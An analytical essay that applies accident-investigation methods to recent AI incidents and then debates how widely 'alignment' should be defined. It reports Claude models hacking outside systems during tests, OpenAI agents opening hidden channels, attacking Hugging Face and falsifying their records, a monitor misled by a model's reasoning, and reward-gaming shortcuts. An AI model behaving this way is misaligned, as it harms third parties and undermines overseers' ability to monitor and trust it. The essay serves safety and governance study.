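AI companies have been more open than most about some of their own accidents. In the summer of 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. Both companies later published accounts of what had gone wrong, which outsiders can use to try applying accident analysis to a developer's decisions about testing, staffing and release. Researchers were already adapting its methods to AI, mostly by drawing lessons from older disasters or looking for hazards in advance.

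### Six lessons from older disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people usually knew about the dangers behind famous disasters and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. The title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and "AUC" is a measure of how well a model scores on a test. They list six "unlearned lessons":

| Lesson | A past disaster | An example from AI |
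|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | NASA never put together what its staff knew about the O-rings | A health-care algorithm judged need by past spending and underestimated how ill Black patients were |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX under business pressure | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | The Soviet Union built reactors in haste before Chernobyl | Companies hurry products out for fear of their competitors |
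| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test revealed a weakness | Meta ignored its own research on Instagram and teenage girls, according to a former employee |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers treat good scores on standard tests as proof of safety |
| Responsibility slides down to operators | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France 447 | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona |

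The evidence is uneven. The health-care algorithm, Instagram and the Uber crash are specific cases, but the other three AI examples are general descriptions of the industry. Kroll and colleagues also illustrate haste with the submarine USS Scorpion, which was lost in 1968 after the Navy cut short its overhaul, but the Navy never established why it sank. They cite Perrow for the fifth lesson and use Chernobyl as the example, although Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a system accident. Rushed work and unwelcome news are also common in companies that never have a disaster. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting which AI company will have an accident.

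Kroll and colleagues want developers to give safety staff senior posts, keep track of who is responsible for each requirement, and examine near misses critically. They also want companies to employ people to challenge claims that a system is safe, but experiments on teams suggest that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues see the role as a formality. Critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. Even then, raising a concern may change nothing unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. For example, Thiokol's engineers objected to Challenger's launch, but four managers overruled them.

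Much of this comes from system safety, the engineering tradition that Leveson represents. The AI researchers Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe have helped bring it into their field. Kroll and colleagues cite them for the view that AI safety is as social and organizational as safety in older complex systems, regardless of the underlying technology. Kroll and colleagues also cite Dobbe's complaint that many current methods confuse making a product work better with making it safe, and leave front-line developers or users responsible for the rest. A developer who takes this approach starts with the possible harms and the organization that will use the model, and treats a good test score as information about one component of the system.

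### Two control structures

Dobbe took part in a study that applied this approach to Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in one Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), used STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance. Six people from the city government, the ombudsman's office and two civil society organizations marked up a draft map, and the researchers combined the results into a control structure.

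The structure includes the citizen, the caseworker, the company that developed Avola, the aldermen who commissioned it, the city council, the interior ministry and both houses of parliament. It also includes the courts and the ombudsman, as places to take a complaint. One member of the ombudsman's staff called the link between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map.

The analysis identified losses to prevent, including wrongly denying benefits, letting the program's performance decline, and leaving citizens unable to contest a decision. It also described four ways such losses could happen. In one scenario, a citizen's records are out of date and a caseworker who trusts Avola too much approves its mistaken advice. In another, staff handle complaints one at a time, nobody notices a pattern, and the developer never corrects the program. This scenario is quite plausible,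 because the city noted in its own assessment that nobody tracked error rates. The obvious remedy is to count errors, look at complaints together and send the results to the developer.

These scenarios are possibilities, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the city's assessment. They learned little about the developer's decisions because they did not interview its staff. The study shows that STPA can map the organizations around an algorithm. But Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method works on a program that learned its behaviour from data.

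*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the concern that people might lose control of advanced AI, which Kroll and colleagues largely dismiss. One common definition of loss of control is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In STAMP, control is lost whenever a system breaks its safety constraints, so the contamination of Walkerton's water counts as a loss of control. This broader definition lets analysts compare many kinds of failure, but it blurs the difference between a contaminated well and the permanent loss of control over AI that many researchers in the field fear.

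Barrett and colleagues use a basic control structure with no named organizations. It consists of a controller, an actuator that carries out its commands, the process it controls, and a sensor that reports back. AI can be the controller or part of the process. Their analysis produced prompts that connect typical failures of each part, such as a controller's incorrect model of the process, with particular features of AI. They tried the prompts on an example in which a national intelligence agency monitors chats using AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions themselves.

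Barrett and colleagues deliberately limited the framework to simple systems that are already operating. They did not address whether a company should train or release a model, so most developer conduct falls outside it. They also left groups of agents for future work, and less than a year later there was a case to study involving agents at OpenAI.

### Claude models in outside systems

The incidents at Anthropic are closer to the simple structure, because each run involved only one model. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of information from a target machine. In four incidents, Claude models reached the real internet during these tests and entered outside organizations' systems. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

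Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) traced the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that built the tests. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. The company now found that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly continued with actions that could do harm. It also regretted having relied on what Claude said it believed. Investigators traditionally blame the operator first and find the organization's faults later. Anthropic instead began with the test arrangements and later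 found fault with the models, which correspond to the operator.

Applying the steps of CAST to Anthropic's published accounts gives a simple control structure:

| Level | Responsibility | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model | Complete the exercise without harming outsiders | It discounted evidence that its surroundings were real, or assumed that a real target was fair game |
| Test environment | Keep the exercise off the internet | The connection was open, and the instructions denied it |
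| Test staff at Anthropic and Irregular | Check the isolation, set limits and watch the runs | They misunderstood each other, did not catch the open connection and did not say which systems were off limits |
| Training and audit staff | Teach the model when to stop, and find dangerous behaviour before release | They left some relevant training out of one model, and their audits missed the problem |
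| Anthropic's managers | Set priorities, staffing and release decisions | A company-wide security drive overlooked outside tests |

Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause. In Reason's terms it was a latent condition, because it existed before each run began and the models' own actions came closest to the harm. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated, so the open connection was a necessary cause of all four. The missing training could help explain only the case involving a model called Claude Mythos 5.

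However, isolating the environments would not correct the models' behavior. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions. Investigators who stopped at the misconfiguration would have missed a problem that could recur wherever a model has legitimate internet access.

Unlike air crash investigators, Anthropic's investigators could also restart the "operator" (the AI model) from a chosen moment and change the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A third model had stopped by itself in the original incident but continued in most reruns, so stopping the first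 time may have been luck.

This is a substitution test on copies of the same model, and it can support but-for claims that would be guesswork with a human pilot. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. However, the models sometimes concluded, correctly, that this environment was fake, so the percentages may not carry over to real incidents.

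### Staffing, schedule and review

A CAST analyst would next ask why the people higher up acted as they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fair amount of detail on staffing. In April the company began a drive to strengthen security and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The drive overlooked tests, especially those in partners' environments, and staff generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. An analyst would still need to know who was responsible for checking Irregular's environments, whether that person had enough time and authority, and who decided that other work was more urgent.

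The evidence about scheduling comes from training, in which models practise on sets of tasks called training environments and receive rewards for succeeding. A badly designed environment can reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In some cases, reviewers also dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. The company then froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The freeze shows that managers were willing to interrupt production. But judging the earlier haste would require knowing who set the pace, whether release dates or competitors influenced it, and when managers first heard that the checks were falling behind.

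The most revealing decision was Anthropic's final choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained the first on tasks it had made impossible, rewarding the model only for accepting failure and not trying to get around the obstacle. It left this training out of the second, partly because staff suspected that it made models lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation that Anthropic had seen before. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it. In September Anthropic called leaving out the training a mistake "stemming from imperfect information", and said the omission had probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

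This choice fits Reason's explanation of why production tends to win over safety, since the gain in usability was obvious and the loss of safety was small and uncertain. It also resembles Mulloy's habit at NASA of asking whether the latest O-ring damage was within past experience. Normalization of deviance requires people to accept a departure from a standard repeatedly, so a single choice does not qualify. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models, so repeated acceptance is possible, but only the records of those earlier releases could establish it. They might also show whether anyone argued for the safer version of Mythos 5, and whether that person could have blocked the less safe one.

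All of this evidence comes from the company under examination. Anthropic writes that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That attitude may help staff speak openly, but outsiders still see only what the company chose to publish. Anthropic also signed an agreement for an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information.

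### METR's remit at OpenAI

METR had already investigated a larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI started a security test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attacking agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

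Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company and METR had agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The dates OpenAI set also excluded earlier unauthorized message boards, which had appeared in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

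METR therefore examined the bottom of the control structure, and OpenAI examined its own decisions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its findings on the same day as METR. METR had not seen OpenAI's findings beforehand and had no remit to check them. Its position was much like that of the inquiry that may examine only "operations at the pool" and never the council's budget. METR was open about this restriction, and it produced an unusually detailed account of the agents' behaviour.

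METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report marks every removal important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. An agency with a legal right of entry would not face the same pressure.

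One of METR's findings does point towards people higher up. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. Some of the models at Anthropic also could not reach their intended targets. Containment failed differently at the two companies, but both ran tests that a model could not pass honestly. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. An investigator with access to several companies could find out how often such tests precede incidents and how often models simply give up.

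Others have asked about OpenAI's own conduct. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) requested a list of earlier incidents and asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access to information. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. If the reports are right, an analyst would ask who received the warnings and what they did next, as Sheen asked about the captains' request for a door light.

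California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, the state alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, and that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and speed before safety. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

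These are different kinds of allegations. A hurried culture would be an organizational cause, while knowingly endangering the public would be misconduct. The claim that the attack was foreseeable is especially prone to hindsight bias, so internal warnings from before the attack would be much better evidence than later opinions.

### Where the transfer is weak

A large AI model learns most of its behaviour in training, so nobody has a full specification to check it against, as an engineer has for a relief valve. STPA can still handle limits on the whole system, such as a rule that no test may reach the internet. It is less helpful with a requirement that the model recognize when its surroundings are real, because nobody knows how to define or test that completely. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause, whereas in the English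 reactor accident an analyst could find the instruction that made the computer freeze the controls.

Kroll and colleagues would reply that surprising behaviour is not new in complex software. They complain that developers assume machine learning is entirely novel and so have abandoned the normal practice of writing down requirements. The criticism is fair for the test environments, where ordinary checks would have caught the open connection. It is less convincing for the models, because writing down a requirement does not tell developers how to train a model to meet it.

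Unlike a chemical reactor, an AI system may also make its own plans and look for gaps in its safety system. OpenAI's agents opened communication channels that OpenAI had not intended. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Safety science has some experience with this, since Walkerton's operators also falsified records. But the Walkerton case involved two brothers and a small staff, whereas the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Estimates that treat failures as independent are of little use when parts of a system can cooperate to defeat a defence.

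Feedback can mislead even without deception. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing AI monitors would have noticed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it read Mythos 5's written reasoning and concluded that the surroundings were simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In STAMP's terms, the controller that was supposed to catch the model's mistake had adopted the same mistaken picture of the world. Investigators can be misled too. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators.

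The largest practical gap is that no established body investigates AI accidents. In aviation, agencies such as the NTSB investigate accidents whether or not the company wants them to. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. METR, which has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

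Such a body would also need reports of incidents that caused no harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and health care, where formal reporting systems collect near misses as well as accidents and let analysts look for patterns across many cases.

For now, California's lawsuit may bring out more of a developer's records than any safety investigation has, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other. But the lawsuit is meant to establish liability, so the people who know most about OpenAI's decisions have good reason to say as little as possible.

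## Whether the precedent supports a wider meaning of AI alignment

California's lawsuit is about what OpenAI's managers did, and METR's report was about what the company's models did. People who work on AI disagree about whether "AI alignment" should cover both. Both sides can cite safety scientists, who extended their search for the causes of accidents to management decisions but mostly kept the old names for what they found.

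### Two definitions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give the narrow definition, under which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They cite, among others, a 2018 statement by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Because this definition concerns what the system tries to do, a model that books the wrong flight after misreading a request may still be aligned, but one that does so because it has learned to favour one airline is misaligned.

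Under this definition, it makes no difference whether the request was wise or decent. The essay *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes calling this property "aimability" and the separate work of choosing good goals "goalcraft". The narrow definition also leaves open whose wishes count if designers and users disagree.

On the wide definition, alignment means that an AI system and the institutions that build and run it together serve people well. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system can do exactly what its company wants and still cause harm, because the company's goals may conflict with other people's. For example, people may join a social network for meaningful connection. The recommendation program treats this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. A program that serves the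 company perfectly may therefore keep people scrolling long after they would rather stop.

Other writers widen the term in different ways. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, propose an approach to alignment that considers the needs and responsibilities of users, developers and society. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, who may have different goals or know things the employer doesn't. With an AI system as the agent, LaCroix describes three ways in which alignment can fail:

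- Objectives: the system's formal goal does not match what people really want from it.
- Information: people cannot see or check what the system is doing.
- Principals: the system serves some people at the expense of others.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, and that people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

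Not all of these wider definitions cover the developer's conduct. A definition can widen the range of people whose values a model should respect and still apply only to the model. For example, in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) use "sociotechnical alignment" to mean the social desirability of an AI system's behaviour. Edelman and colleagues also want to align the institutions. In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) takes this to mean that regulators should assess an institution's integrity as well as its model's safety, and uses the term "institutional safety". The evidence from ferries and space shuttles is about organizations, so it bears mainly on the definitions that include institutions.

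### Accidents, misuse and structure

A related dispute is over how to classify the risks from AI. In 2019, people usually divided them into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. As a result, they argued, people call for more careful engineers or for punishing the culprit, and overlook earlier chances to prevent the harm.

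They added a third perspective, "structure", meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. AI can change these. For example, if AI helped states find one another's hidden missiles and submarines, a government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though no AI system had failed and nobody had misused one.

The structure can also make AI more dangerous, as in the Uber crash in Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked beyond the car to the pressure on its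 makers, much as Sheen looked beyond the Herald's doors to its timetable.

Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers, uses four categories in its plan for preventing severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*:

| Area of risk | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user |
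| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile AI |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

"Knowingly" is used very broadly here and covers a bias that the model picked up in training. Shah and colleagues chose these areas because they need different remedies. They say the areas can overlap and do not cover everything, and they acknowledge that other writers use "alignment" more broadly. Their plan leaves out structural risks, partly because these often require new norms or institutions, which are much harder for a developer to provide than technical safeguards.

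A dishonest developer does not fit well into any of the four areas. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm the developer did not intend, so neither covers a developer who wants the harm or hides the danger. The harm is also not structural if one company could have prevented it by behaving differently. The list should have a fifth entry, misconduct, for knowing or reckless breaches of duty.

The AI researcher David Krueger had complained about a similar gap in the older division between accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that calling a disaster an "accident" makes it sound unforeseeable and so excuses the developers, while calling it "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it to happen. He expects something in between, in which fairly selfish people accept a risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

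Several people who replied to Krueger defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later lead author on Google DeepMind's plan, pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" was the one that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. They are right about how accident investigators use the word. But Krueger mainly objected to sorting every risk into one of two categories, accident or misuse, and Byrnes agreed that this pair does not work well for the most extreme risks from AI.

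### Arguments for widening

Leveson's point that safety belongs to a whole system is probably the most useful one for defending a wider meaning of AI alignment. Kroll and colleagues apply it to AI and define an "AI system" to include the model, review procedures, incentives and even political and economic forces. In the social network example, users are worse off even though the program does what the company wants and the company does what its investors want. If the purpose of alignment research is to make AI turn out well for people, research that covers only the model will miss cases like this.

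Reason's work suggests another argument, although he was not writing about AI. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has the right aims. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can reach. The same managers fund both defences and set their deadlines, so the two are less independent than they look. A rushed release could leave too little time to check the training or test the monitor, just as one budget cut weakened all four defences in the earlier example. Someone who studied only the technical defences might miss this shared cause.

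Causes outside the definition may also get no remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar point about accidents and misuse, and it fits the finding that investigators' manuals shape what they look for. Names can affect who gets money and who is responsible. A company with an alignment team has given somebody a budget and a duty to work on whatever "alignment" means there. If it means only the model's aims, it may be nobody's job to ask whether the release date is safe. Kroll and colleagues' complaint that responsibility ends up with front-line developers and users is a reason to take this seriously.

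Edelman and colleagues have a more ambitious reason for treating models and institutions together. They think the same tool might help to align both. In their view, current methods represent people's values badly. A record of preferences, such as a list of someone's clicks, does not distinguish a lasting value from an addiction. Written principles are more flexible but too loose to guide reasoning reliably. They propose "thick models of value", which would have enough structure to show why people care about something and how it relates to their other values and to the people around them. A recommendation program, the company that runs it and a regulator could then all work from the same description of what users want.

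If this worked, it would be a good reason to have one field with one name. But Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and it would help most where an institution misunderstands what people value. That was seldom the main problem in the accidents that safety scientists studied. The managers at Townsend knew that their passengers wanted to reach Dover safely, even without a better model of their values, but they needed to take a captain's request for an indicator light seriously and pay for it.

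### Arguments for keeping the term narrow

Leveson widened the analysis of accidents but still distinguished "reliability" from "safety", so an engineer can call a valve reliable even while calling the company that runs the plant dangerous. Similarly, "AI safety" could be the broad term, covering models, users, developers and regulators, while "alignment" could still mean one property of a model.

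Kroll and colleagues already write roughly this way. They list a model's scores on alignment tests among the properties of components, along with its fairness scores and its robustness to unusual inputs. They consider such properties necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They therefore reach broad conclusions about organizations without a broad definition of alignment. Anyone who cites them to support the wide definition has to explain why they did not use it themselves.

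A narrow property is also easier to investigate. According to Shah and colleagues, misalignment is a property of the model, so investigators can assess it for particular inputs by examining the model alone. To assess misuse, mistakes or structural risks, investigators also have to know how and where people are using the model. Misalignment can still be hard to find, since Anthropic's models behaved differently depending on how real their surroundings seemed.

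LaCroix rejects the idea that alignment is a single technical property of a model, because a system is always aligned with somebody in particular. One of LaCroix's examples is predictive policing, in which software uses past arrests to forecast crime. If the arrest records are biased, the people most affected by the forecasts also have the least power to correct them. The software might suit the police department well and those people badly. This is a good reason to say whom a system is aligned with, but not to include the police department in the definition of alignment. Reliability is relative too, since it depends on a specification that somebody wrote, and engineers handle this by naming the specification.

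The most persuasive argument for the narrow term is that alignment can be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a hypothetical future AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of thinking. If it were misaligned, it might try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. But an aligned AI would do what its operators wanted, and they might want to set up a dictatorship. They could carry out such a plan only if the AI reliably obeyed them, so better alignment can increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly have this effect, but that other techniques could avoid it.

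This trade-off is impossible to state if "aligned" means "good for people", because an AI that helped a dictator would then be misaligned by definition. Leveson needed separate words for reliability and safety for much the same reason, since improving one can reduce the other. Even a defender of the wide definition would need a word for obedience to argue, perhaps correctly, that the trade-off shows why obedience is the wrong goal.

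A broad term can also become vague. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. There is some evidence that this has happened. Dönmez and Falenska collected 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment, published between 2022 and 2025, from the main online archive of research on language and computing. Their annotators read the titles and abstracts and labelled the kind of behaviour each paper was trying to produce, and the most common label was "underspecified".

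This evidence is limited, because a paper may specify in the body what it leaves out of the abstract, and the review did not compare these papers with work that uses the narrow definition. The papers were also about the behaviour of AI systems, and a definition that included companies and regulators would give authors even more to specify. Edelman and colleagues and LaCroix would answer that they are trying to make the wide idea more precise, and LaCroix's three kinds of failure do help with that.

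The wide definition also inherits the problem of where to stop tracing causes. If a model is misaligned because its developer is, the developer may be misaligned because of its investors, and the investors because of the law. Edelman and colleagues' own example runs from the user up to the market. Without a stop rule, "this system is misaligned" could refer to a problem with anything from a training method to capitalism. Defenders of the wide definition can fairly reply that the same regress begins when anyone asks why a model is misaligned in the narrow sense. But under the narrow definition, people can agree that the model is misaligned before they agree on how far back to trace the causes.

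A wider meaning of "alignment" can make it unclear who has to fix what. In the replies to Krueger, Rob Bensinger objected to renaming accident risk "recklessness". He thought that researchers who did not feel reckless would ignore the warning, and that arguments about developers' psychology would distract people from the properties of the AI itself. He was objecting to a different word, but his concern applies here too. An engineer who is told that "the company and its model are misaligned" does not know whether to change the training data or complain to the board.

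Defenders of the wide term can still argue that giving a problem its own name doesn't guarantee that it gets attention. Google DeepMind's plan identifies structural risks but sets them aside. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and say that technical solutions need effective governance alongside them, but the plan offers no remedy for structural risks. But widening the term might not help either. A company could rename its policy department "institutional alignment" without giving it any power over a release. It could also move money from research on models to work on institutions and report the same total spending on alignment. Researchers could test whether names matter as much as both sides suppose by comparing how funders and companies that define alignment differently spend their money, and who in each company can stop a release.

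Researchers can also study the organization closely without calling its decisions misalignment. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list decisions that shape how a model turns out, such as whom to hire to rate its answers, how to settle disagreements between raters, which tests to use and which harms to treat as most important. They then ask what kind of reasoning lies behind each decision, for example whether a company chose its raters because they were cheap or because they were experts. Safety scientists did something similar when they traced a badly maintained valve to a budget, since they could call the budget a cause of the valve's failure without classing it as an equipment fault.

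### Four cases

This table shows how people can describe four simple cases under each definition. The narrow column also uses the terms "misuse" and "misconduct", because people who define alignment narrowly need other words for other problems.

| Case | Narrow definition | Wide definition | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has an aim that nobody intended | Misalignment | Misalignment | Change the training |
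| An obedient model helps a user do harm | Misuse | Misalignment | Restrict access and monitor use |
| A developer hides a test result | Misconduct | Misalignment | Give outsiders access to results and penalize concealment |
| A rushed developer releases a misaligned model | Misalignment with an organizational cause | Misalignment | Retrain the model and change how the company approves releases |

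The first case is the easiest because both definitions count it as misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe a model that writes computer code and earns a reward whenever the company puts its code into use. The model learns to get its code accepted rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts when the human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Someone using the wide definition would also ask why the company chose that reward, but someone using the narrow definition can ask this too.

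In the second case, a hacker asks a model to help attack a power grid, and it does. The model is aligned with its user but may not be aligned with its developer, who perhaps trained it to refuse. The narrow definition therefore gives a clear answer only once we specify whose intentions count. Google DeepMind's categories judge every case by the developer's intent, so they classify this one as misuse. But this approach fails if the developer plans the attack, because the model is then aligned with both its user and its developer. The attack does not fit DeepMind's definition of misuse, although it is plainly misuse in the ordinary sense, as well as misconduct.

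Under the wide definition, the hacker's model and the code-writing model are both parts of misaligned systems, but this obscures the most practical difference between them. Making a model more obedient to its user would help with the code-writing model and would make the hacker more dangerous.

In the third case, a company finds in testing that its model gives dangerous medical advice to one group of patients, and leaves the result out of its public report. The model would behave the same way if the company had published the result, so on the narrow definition the concealment is not an alignment problem, however serious it is. This is the best example of what supporters of the wider definition fear, because someone who thinks of AI safety as mainly alignment could easily overlook the concealment.

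The wide definition includes the concealment but does not distinguish it from an honest failure. LaCroix's scheme could place the concealment under information, since it leaves patients and regulators unable to judge the system, but a model that nobody understands belongs under the same heading. Research is the remedy for an obscure model, whereas a dishonest company may need to be prosecuted. Safety scientists learned to ask what people knew and intended before deciding how to respond, and anyone using a wide definition of alignment would have to do the same.

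The fourth case combines a faulty model with a faulty decision. Suppose the company from the first case had planned six weeks of tests that would have exposed the model's short cuts, but cut the testing to two weeks because a competitor was about to release a similar product. On the narrow definition, the model is misaligned, and the shorter testing is an organizational cause of the harm that followed its release. The shorter testing removed the best chance of catching the model's aim, though it did not create that aim. Whether the decision was also misconduct depends on what the managers knew. It may have been reckless if they had already seen signs of the short cuts, or an ordinary misjudgement if nothing had looked wrong.

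Under the wide definition, the whole arrangement is misaligned, which correctly suggests that retraining the model will not be enough. But to decide what else to do, people would again have to separate the model's aim from the deadline. They could do this with the terms "model alignment" and "institutional alignment". "Model alignment" would then mean what "alignment" means under the narrow definition, and the disagreement would be mostly about whether the two belong in one field.

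The competitor also raises the question of whether the harm was structural, which neither definition of alignment answers. By Shah and colleagues' test it was not, because this company could have prevented it by finishing its tests. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably still look for a structural cause, as they did in the Uber crash, because the competition made a hasty release more likely. Both views can be right. More care at this company would have prevented this release, but if its rivals are under the same pressure, one of them may make the next hasty release. Only a rule that applies to all of them would deal with that.
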